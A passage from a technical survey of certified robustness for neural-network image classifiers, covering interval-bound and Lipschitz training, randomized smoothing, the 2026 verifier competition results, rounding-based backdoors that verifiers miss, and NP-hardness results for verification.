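The best weight on the interval loss is often very small. Melis and colleagues tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As they lowered the weight, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

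The newest methods also train the network to imitate a teacher, an adversarially trained network with good clean accuracy. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the new network's last hidden layer to produce outputs close to the teacher's. Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by about one percentage point and left certified accuracy roughly unchanged.

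AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, imitates the teacher's output probabilities instead. In their direct comparison at 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.2% and CC-Dist 59.8%. Both methods used the same teacher and settings, but the settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might help CC-Dist. De Palma's best figure for CC-Dist is 64.6%, so the real difference is probably closer to half a point. CC-Dist has the higher clean accuracy.

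Kaulen and colleagues think the field has misjudged its progress by comparing only one configuration of each method. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so they searched 300 configurations per method on each benchmark and compared the best trade-offs. With this tuning, the older SABR reached 80.2% clean and 64.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, MTL-IBP reached 39.8% clean and 30.7% certified accuracy, compared with AD-CERT's published 28.2% certified accuracy at nearly the same clean accuracy.

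At a radius of 8/255, plain IBP, the oldest method, reaches 35.35% certified accuracy when retuned, and AD-CERT, the newest, reaches 35.84%. Kaulen and colleagues count a difference as meaningful only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw between training runs, so this 0.49-point gap does not clearly show that AD-CERT is better.

The absolute figures are also somewhat too high. Researchers in this area commonly choose their settings using the same test images on which they report results, and Kaulen and colleagues did so too, to keep their results comparable. When they chose settings on separate images, the trade-offs on the test set were worse.

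### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A different approach makes the certificate almost free. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the outputs of a network can't change quickly, a clear lead for one label must survive some distance in every direction. For the l2 norm, the certified radius is

R = margin / (√2 · L),

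where the margin is the highest output minus the second highest. The √2 is there because one output can fall while the other rises. For l-infinity distances, with L measured in that norm, a 2 takes its place. When L = 1, a margin of 0.2 is enough for an l2 radius of 36/255. The only computation needed is one ordinary evaluation of the network.

The hard part is getting a small, known Lipschitz constant L. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. The constant of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1.

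In the two-neuron example, the hidden layer stretches every vector by √2 and the output weights (1, 1) contribute another √2, so the output y can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. The competing output is fixed at 2.5, which gives a margin of 2.5 at (0, 0), so the prediction there cannot change within a distance of 2.5/2 = 1.25. The √2 in the formula isn't needed because only one output varies. This bound is exact, since y reaches 2.5 at (1.25, 0).

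The bound is exact here partly because the hidden layer stretches all directions equally. Layers in an ordinary trained network stretch some directions much more than others, and the directions that successive layers stretch most rarely line up. As a result, the product of the constants is far too high and the certified radius is close to zero.

A large margin does not by itself make a network robust, because multiplying all outputs by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L by ten. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

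Designers therefore build networks from layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Designers can add a penalty during training that pushes the weights towards orthogonality, compute orthogonal matrices from unrestricted parameters, or restrict each update so that the matrix stays orthogonal. The loss must also reward large margins, because otherwise the certificates are valid but cover too small a radius to be useful.

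ReLU suits these networks poorly because it sets negative values to zero, which shrinks distances. Many designs replace it with operations that sort values or take absolute values. However, Brau and colleagues report a theorem that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The question is open for functions with several outputs.

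The strongest recent design is LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). It mixes information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some values by one position, which preserves distances exactly. It uses absolute values in place of ReLU, so it is not strictly a ReLU network. With 256 million parameters, it reaches 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.2% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255.

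Making the network even larger raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, because CIFAR-10 has too few images. Hu and colleagues then added training images generated by a diffusion model. With these images and 512 million parameters, clean accuracy rose to 92.7% and certified accuracy to 81.7%. Extra data generally helps Lipschitz networks, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

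The choice of radius can change which network looks best. At a radius of 108/255, an older Lipschitz network called AOL certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images, while the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 43.3%. But AOL's clean accuracy is 71.6%, and at 36/255 its certified accuracy is 9 points below LipNeXt's.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced SortNet, the best-known Lipschitz design for l-infinity distances. SortNet reaches 40.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, well above any ReLU network trained with interval bounds. At 2/255 it reaches 56.9%, below the 65.1% of ReLU networks trained with AD-CERT. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

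### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify the predictions of any classifier, however large, by changing how it makes them. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the classifier f on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. This defines a new, smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the label that f(x + noise) is most likely to give.

The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ. Suppose that f gives the top label with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then g keeps its answer for every change of l2 size less than

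R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R about 1.16. For p = 0.6, R is only about 0.13.

The formula comes from the case of a classifier with a flat boundary. If x is at distance d from the boundary, a noisy copy of x stays on the right side with probability Φ(d/σ). Putting this probability into the formula as p gives R = d. No other classifier with the same p can have a closer boundary after smoothing.

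This guarantee again follows from a Lipschitz bound. If q(x) is the probability that f gives a particular label on a noisy copy of x, then Φ⁻¹(q(x)) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for any f. For the top label, Φ⁻¹(q(x)) is at least Φ⁻¹(p) at the original input and is 0 when q is 1/2, so that label keeps a majority for a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p). If p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the second label, a more general radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which equals σΦ⁻¹(p) when p_B = 1 − p.

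The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. A tiny perturbation may still change the original network f's prediction, so a company that certifies g must also deploy g, which means running f on many noisy copies of each input.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate uses a statistical lower bound. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses the usual settings of 100,000 noisy samples and an error probability of 0.001. Each certificate therefore has up to a one in a thousand chance of using a wrong bound, and one such error over 1,000 images would be unsurprising.

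Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, the lower bound on p is about 0.99993, so R cannot exceed 3.8σ, which is 0.95 when σ = 0.25. In the digit experiments of *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), standard smoothing with σ = 0.25 certified 69.0% of images at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

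Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% error rate unacceptable where security is critical, and they note that smoothing takes so much computation that most evaluations have used 1,000 images or fewer. They are arguing for a competing method, but smoothing does require heavy computation. Its advantage is that it can use the best available networks, because no verifier needs to analyse their internals. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for instance, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to a large pre-trained classifier that scores 88.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

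### The best current figures

The table shows leading results for deterministic certificates, which carry no probability of statistical error. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs, and ImageNet64 is a version reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The higher SortNet figure comes from *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which retrained the network with generated images. That figure is older than the other results but still higher than those of the recent ReLU networks.

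| Test set and radius | Method | Model size | Clean | Certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | AD-CERT | 7-layer ReLU network | 79.2% | 65.1% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | AD-CERT | 7-layer ReLU network | 53.7% | 35.8% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | SortNet, generated images | 6 layers, 5,120 wide | about 55% | 41.8% | *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* |
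| CIFAR-10, l2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, l2 36/255 | LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet64, l-infinity 1/255 | CC-Dist | 7-layer ReLU network | 28.6% | 14.1% | De Palma |
| ImageNet, l2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, l2 radius 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

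The CIFAR-10 rows with different norms can't be compared directly. An l-infinity ball of radius 2/255 includes changes with an l2 size about three times the limit of an l2 ball of radius 36/255. But the l2 ball allows a single colour value to change by 36 steps, while the l-infinity ball allows only 2.

Clean accuracy falls most at larger radii and on harder test sets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is almost 20 points below its teacher's. The two LipNeXt rows for ImageNet are separate networks, each trained for its radius, and clean accuracy is 57.0% at radius 36/255 and 41.0% at radius 1. The classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy has no certificate of its own, so a user who wants a deterministic guarantee at radius 1 would have to accept more than five times as many errors on ordinary photographs.

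Larger networks have achieved higher certified accuracy on ImageNet, though the gains are smaller than one might expect from their parameter counts. At radius 36/255, BRONet certified 40.7% with 86 million parameters and generated training images. LipNeXt certifies half a percentage point more with over twenty times as many parameters and no generated images. The gain is clearer at radius 1, where LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters.

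## Tests of the verifiers: what they solve and where they err

The certified accuracies of ReLU networks depend on verifiers, which can run out of time or contain bugs. The main public test of their speed and correctness is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July 2026.

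### The 2026 competition

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related problems. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that every benchmark counts equally.

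Thirteen tools took part. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and an extended track had six more benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for. The table shows the regular-track results of six tools. The last column counts wrong answers together with missing or invalid counterexamples, because the organisers do not report them separately.

| Tool | Solved | Proved | Refuted | Penalties |
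|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. That year Kaulen and colleagues counted 2,575 solved problems for α,β-CROWN (1,493 proved and 1,082 refuted) and 2,437 for NeuralSAT, which came second. The totals for the two years are not comparable, because the 2025 competition had only 16 regular benchmarks, plus nine extended ones.

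Vibecheck, a new verifier, came second in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines mostly known methods, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound. It solved 98% as many problems as α,β-CROWN and received no penalties.

The totals make the verifiers look stronger than they are on hard problems. Nearly a third of the problems (1,080) come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, runs an attack, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without branching if these fail. It still solved 46% of all the problems. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as any other tool (33) but proved no properties,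 while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

The next table gives an idea of the sizes involved.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| ImageNet classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
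| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons in six layers, while the larger CIFAR-100 classifier has 19 convolutional layers. ACAS Xu problems originally took from seconds to days to solve, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems with a time limit of just under two minutes per problem.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet they are hard to verify because they contain several kinds of nonlinear operation besides ReLU and because the benchmark leaves out images for which robustness is easy to prove.

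For one benchmark, the designer trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One of the CIFAR-10 networks has 83.5% clean accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy at 2/255, both slightly better than AD-CERT's. A wider version has higher clean accuracy, 85.4%, but only 60.3% certified accuracy. However, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and on 6.6% for the narrower one. If all the undecided images are robust, the wider network's true robust accuracy is 74.6% and the narrower one's is 72.6%, which makes the wider network the more robust of the two. Certified accuracy at this radius therefore depends partly on how many images the verifier can decide within the time limit.

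### Who checks a "true" answer?

The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for an answer of "true". They mark that answer wrong only if another tool submits a valid counterexample, so without one, a false proof goes unnoticed.

A low number of penalties is therefore weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and returns "true" if none of them violates the property. Its developer says this is not a proof, but the organisers credited it with 204 proved properties in 2026 and penalised it only twice.

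A high number of penalties is also hard to interpret. A new tool called Agate received 955, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. An invalid counterexample is much less dangerous than a false proof.

In 2023 the Marabou team reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount in *SoundnessBench*.

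On the same benchmark in 2026, a tool called ACT received full marks for proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123 and Vibecheck 111. The proofs may be correct, since nobody has refuted any of the 200 properties and ACT includes a check that compares its bounds with the network's outputs on sampled inputs. But ACT proved only 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and received ten penalties elsewhere, so somebody should examine the 200 proofs before anyone relies on them.

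### Planted counterexamples

Testing verifiers on problems with known answers can reveal their errors. One competition benchmark encodes logic formulas as ReLU networks, and SoundnessBench uses networks trained to have hidden counterexamples.

Zhou and colleagues choose a random point near the edge of a ball around an input. They train the network to misclassify this point by a small margin but resist attacks everywhere else in the ball. These aims conflict, and training against only the newest attack tended to undo earlier progress, so they train against the 300 most recent perturbations for each input.

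They then run much stronger attacks, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discard any planted point for which these attacks find a counterexample. Of 260 planted points, 206 remained, across 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs. On the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, which helps explain why attacks miss them. Each network also comes with ten ordinary problems, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

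A verifier that returns "true" on a problem with a planted counterexample has a bug. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did this on two networks with average pooling, which slides a small window over an image and averages the values inside it. The error came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. The library handled only windows that move by their own width, and it computed wrong bounds without warning for any other step. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the bug, because both gave the same wrong answer. The library's developers have since fixed it.

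The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported that it had proved all ten planted problems on one network with tanh activations, and 19 of 20 on vision transformers. Its developers suspect its connection to the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause is still unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, but neither supported the transformers.

The results are better for the simplest ReLU networks. Sixteen of the networks contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs, and no verifier made a false claim on any of their 137 planted problems. This is limited evidence of the verifiers' reliability, because they had only 100 seconds per problem and often ran out of time before making any claim. On the networks with three convolutional layers, for instance, α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting proved just 17.5% of the ordinary problems.

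The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 60 problems, some with planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 and Vibecheck to 39, so the counterexamples are no longer very well hidden. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the year and NeuralSAT received eight. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so problems planted by another group would test their tool more fairly.

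### Real numbers and rounded numbers

A verifier can be free of such bugs and still prove something about the wrong object, because the usual proof ignores the rounding in the deployed network. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0,

because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶. If we subtract first and add the 1 afterwards, the result is 1.

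A neuron in a large layer adds up thousands of products. The order in which a computer adds them depends on the processor, the software and the number of inputs it handles at once. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input on two machines, and sometimes on two runs on the same machine.

This caused trouble in the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the tools under two rules. The strict rule required a counterexample to violate the property on the organisers' own machine, while the looser rule allowed it to miss by up to 0.000001. The table shows the penalties in the regular track.

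| Tool | Strict rule | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

The looser rule accepts more counterexamples, so it counts more "true" answers as mistakes. Some of those answers may have been correct, because a property can hold exactly but fail when the limit moves by a millionth.

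In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed inputs, and they ran the network in one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample's output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it kept its points, but the organisers did not penalise other tools for answering "true". Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise. The reference computation also rounds its numbers, so the rule makes borderline decisions reproducible but does not guarantee that they are correct.

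### Backdoors in the gap

Rounding usually does little harm in an honestly trained network. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, note that trained networks normally tolerate small changes to their weights, which is why they also work in low precision. But a hostile supplier can design a network for which rounding matters a great deal.

Zombori and colleagues showed that rounding errors can make MIPVerify, a theoretically complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming, badly misjudge the robustness of specially designed networks. Rounding errors can also make it miss a backdoor in an otherwise ordinary classifier. Adding a very small perturbation to the weights defeats this particular attack, but the researchers expect that other numerical attacks exist. They conclude that exact verification has to model every detail of the deployed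 computation.

Some verifiers control their own rounding errors carefully, and several of these resisted the 2021 attack. Szász and colleagues showed that controlling these errors is not enough. They built digit classifiers with backdoors that depend on the environment in which the network runs, not on a special input. One classifier was 98.1% accurate in one environment and 0.1% accurate in another. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed at least two of the backdoors. Of the backdoors that all eight missed, one became active in at least one environment the researchers tried, and another never did.

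This is a serious limitation for backdoor defence, where the buyer is worried about a hostile supplier. Even a flawless proof about the real-number function cannot rule out a backdoor that exists only in the deployed copy.

### Sound rounding

A verifier can account for rounding errors by rounding outwards. It rounds the lower end of each range it computes down and the upper end up, so the range always contains the exact real-number result. PyRAT offers this on CPUs, though its developers do not claim it for GPUs.

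With outward rounding, the range a verifier computes for the sum above depends on the order of operations. If the verifier adds 1 to 10¹⁶ first, the result lies between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶ + 2, the nearest numbers that double precision can represent. Subtracting then gives a range of 0 to 2, which contains both possible answers, 0 and 1. If the verifier subtracts first, nothing needs rounding and the range contains only 1, so it excludes the 0 that a machine outputs when it adds first.

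Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds with outward rounding cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations and precision as the deployment. If the order is unknown or changes between runs, the guarantee fails, and the verifier would need to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find it, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

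Changing the deployment may be easier. An operator could fix the order of every operation, though this would slow the computation, and have the verifier follow the same order. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which allows a known limit on the rounding error. They do not offer a verifier for either approach.

### Proofs that another program can check

Proof production addresses bugs in the verifier. Along with the answer "true", the verifier writes out a proof, and a separate program called a proof checker checks it. In the two-neuron example, the proof could list the three cases from branch and bound and, for each case, give a weighted sum from Farkas' lemma that rules out a counterexample. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and redo the sums, so it can be much simpler than the verifier, and people can inspect it more thoroughly.

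Proof production would allow "true" answers to be checked independently, as counterexamples already are, but it is still far from standard. Zhou and colleagues object that it works only for the verifier it was built into, so it cannot test most other tools. NeuralSAT's developers have published work on generating and checking proofs, and Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, but the 2026 rules did not require them.

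A checked proof also applies to the network only if its equations describe the network correctly. If the program that produces the equations translates a layer incorrectly, as auto_LiRPA did with average pooling, a checker that receives the same equations will still accept the proof. If the equations describe the network on real numbers, the checker cannot detect differences caused by rounding. Certifying a deployed network would require a checked proof whose equations model the deployed arithmetic step by step.

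## Hardness theorems: what no fast verifier can do

The number of steps in branch and bound can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Better branching rules have delayed this growth on many networks, but probably no algorithm can avoid it on all of them, because ReLU networks can encode logic problems that no known algorithm solves quickly.

An algorithm is fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time is at most some fixed power of the size of its input. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check. A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything else in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete question has a fast algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

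Deciding whether a property of a neural network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Deciding whether the property holds is in the complementary class, coNP. A fast algorithm for either problem would also solve the other, so people often call both NP-complete.

### Turning a formula into a network

Hardness proofs usually start from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas. A formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", each with three different variables. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

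Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, reduced 3-SAT to network verification in 2017. The version below needs only one hidden layer and adapts a construction by Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The value of a plain variable in a clause is x, and the value of a negated one is 1 − x. The output of the network is the sum of these terms:

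- For each clause, ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three values. If all inputs are 0 or 1, this is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false.
- For each variable, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This equals x up to x = 1/2 and 1 − x after that, so it is zero only at 0 and 1.

No term is negative, so the output is 0 only if every term is 0. That requires every input to be 0 or 1 and every clause to be true. The output therefore reaches 0 somewhere in the box exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

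Take the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c). Its clause terms are

ReLU(1 − a − b − c), ReLU(a + b − c − 1) and ReLU(a − b + c − 1).

| Input (a, b, c) | Clause terms | Variable terms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½ | 1.5 |

The top row is a satisfying assignment. In the middle row, the second clause is false. The variable terms are necessary because halfway values, as in the bottom row, make every clause term zero even if the formula has no solution.

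One more step turns this into a question about local robustness. Suppose the formula has no satisfying assignment. Then rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 leaves some clause false. Before rounding, each of that clause's three values equals the distance its input moves when rounded, so s is the sum of these three distances. The variable terms add up to at least s and the clause term is at least 1 − s, so the output is at least 1 everywhere in the box.

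The construction adds a second label whose output is always 0.5. At the centre of the box the main output is at least 1.5, so the network predicts the main label there. The prediction stays the same within an l-infinity distance of 1/2 of the centre exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. A fast, complete robustness verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

### Repairing the original proof

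A proof of NP-completeness also has to show that the question belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues argued that anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and the proof didn't show that a polynomial number of digits is enough to write them down. They use the activation pattern as the short proof instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program can look for the counterexample. By a standard theorem, if the program has a solution, it has one with polynomially many digits.

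The original reduction from 3-SAT also had an error. It contained a small subnetwork that was supposed to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepts every value in between. They fixed the error, and so did Katz and colleagues in a later version of their paper. The error did not put the theorem in doubt, and the theorem holds even if every weight and bias is one of three numbers: zero, a fixed positive number and a fixed negative number.

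The problem is at least solvable in principle. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves that an algorithm can decide any property of a ReLU network that can be stated with linear inequalities, logical connectives and quantifiers over real numbers. For recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in, even a basic question of this kind is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

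### Which restrictions help

Real networks might have some feature that makes them easier to verify than the worst case. The table shows whether the problem stays hard under several restrictions. It combines results from Sälzer and Lange, from Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, and from Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*. Width means the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

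| Restriction | Finding a counterexample |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of ReLUs | Polynomial |
| Fixed number of inputs and of hidden layers | Polynomial |
| One hidden layer, any number of inputs | NP-complete |
| One input, any number of layers, width 1 | Polynomial |
| One input, any number of layers, width 2 or 3 | Open |
| One input, any number of layers, width 4 | NP-complete |

An algorithm that runs in polynomial time for a fixed number of inputs and layers can still be too slow to use. This one lists all the linear regions and solves a linear program in each. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons, Froese and colleagues show that this takes time proportional to n^(hd) times a polynomial in the size of the problem. The aircraft collision avoidance networks have 5 inputs and 6 layers of 50 neurons, so n^(hd) is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Practical verifiers are far faster on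 these networks, but they aren't guaranteed to be on every network of that size.

A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n. For example, it could run in time 2^d times a fixed power of the network's size, which would be fine for a controller with five inputs. Whether such an algorithm exists was an open problem at COLT 2025, a learning theory conference. Froese and colleagues have since proved that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, none exists even for networks with one hidden layer.

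The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k different colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all neighbours of one another. The network has one input per colour, and each node is assigned a whole number that the input for its colour can take. The output is a sum of narrow spikes of height 1. Some spikes appear when an input is close to the number of a node of its colour, and others when the sum of two inputs is close to the sum for a pair of neighbouring nodes. The numbers come from a sequence beginning 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so each sum identifies one pair.

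For three colours, the output reaches 6 if the graph contains such a trio and never exceeds 5 if it doesn't. The network needs only k inputs, however large the graph is, whereas the 3-SAT network needs one for every variable. Under the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes exponential time, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d, so listing the regions is close to the best possible method in the worst case.

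Verification remains hard for networks with only one input if they can be deep. Each layer can fold the number line, so the number of linear pieces can double with every layer. Bournez and colleagues store a truth assignment in the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. True, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64, or about 0.453. They avoid neighbouring digits because a ReLU network is continuous, so it needs a gap between the two cases to change from one value to another.

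The network also has to reject every number that isn't a valid code. To do this, the construction repeats a two-neuron-wide block whose output is zero only near the 2ⁿ valid codes for n variables. Other layers read off the digits and check the clauses. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends this kind of hardness to networks of width 6 that use common smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

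### Approximate answers and noisy weights

Even approximating the certified radius is hard when changes to the input are measured by l1 distance, the sum of their absolute values. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always compute a radius that is no larger than the true one and within a factor of 0.99 ln n of it, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9, but the theorem concerns growing n and gives no exact figure for any one network.

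Froese and colleagues show that approximating the largest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard, because the approximation would reveal whether the maximum is above zero, which is itself NP-hard to decide. Allowing a small additive error doesn't help either. In the 3-SAT network above, the minimum is either 0 or at least 1, so a fast method for computing it to within 0.4 would solve 3-SAT.

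The same problem makes Lipschitz constants hard to approximate. If we add a ReLU after the output of a hard network, the new network is zero everywhere when the old output was never positive, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is above 0. Approximating the constant to within any factor would distinguish these two cases, so it is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. Designers of Lipschitz networks avoid this problem by using layers with known constants.

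The hard networks might depend on perfectly aligned weights, which training would never produce. The simplex algorithm for linear programs is slow only on finely tuned examples like these, and a little random noise usually makes them easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests whether noise also makes the hard networks easy to verify. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias, where the original weights lie between −1 and 1.

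The proof uses formulas in which either all the clauses can be true together or at least a tenth of them are false under every assignment. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. The difference between the corresponding network outputs grows faster with the number of clauses m than the total effect of the noise does, so the chance that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, no sound and complete verifier can run in expected polynomial time on every noisy network, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

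### Triggers are harder still

To check robustness, a verifier looks for one bad input, but to find a backdoor it has to look for one trigger that works on every input in some region. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether such a trigger exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP, if each pixel of the trigger comes from a finite list of values. Even a program that answered robustness queries instantly would not make trigger detection fast, unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are equal, which few researchers expect.

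The extra difficulty comes from requiring the trigger to work on a whole region of inputs. If it only has to work on a fixed list of images, the problem is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed trigger by stamping it on each image and running the network.

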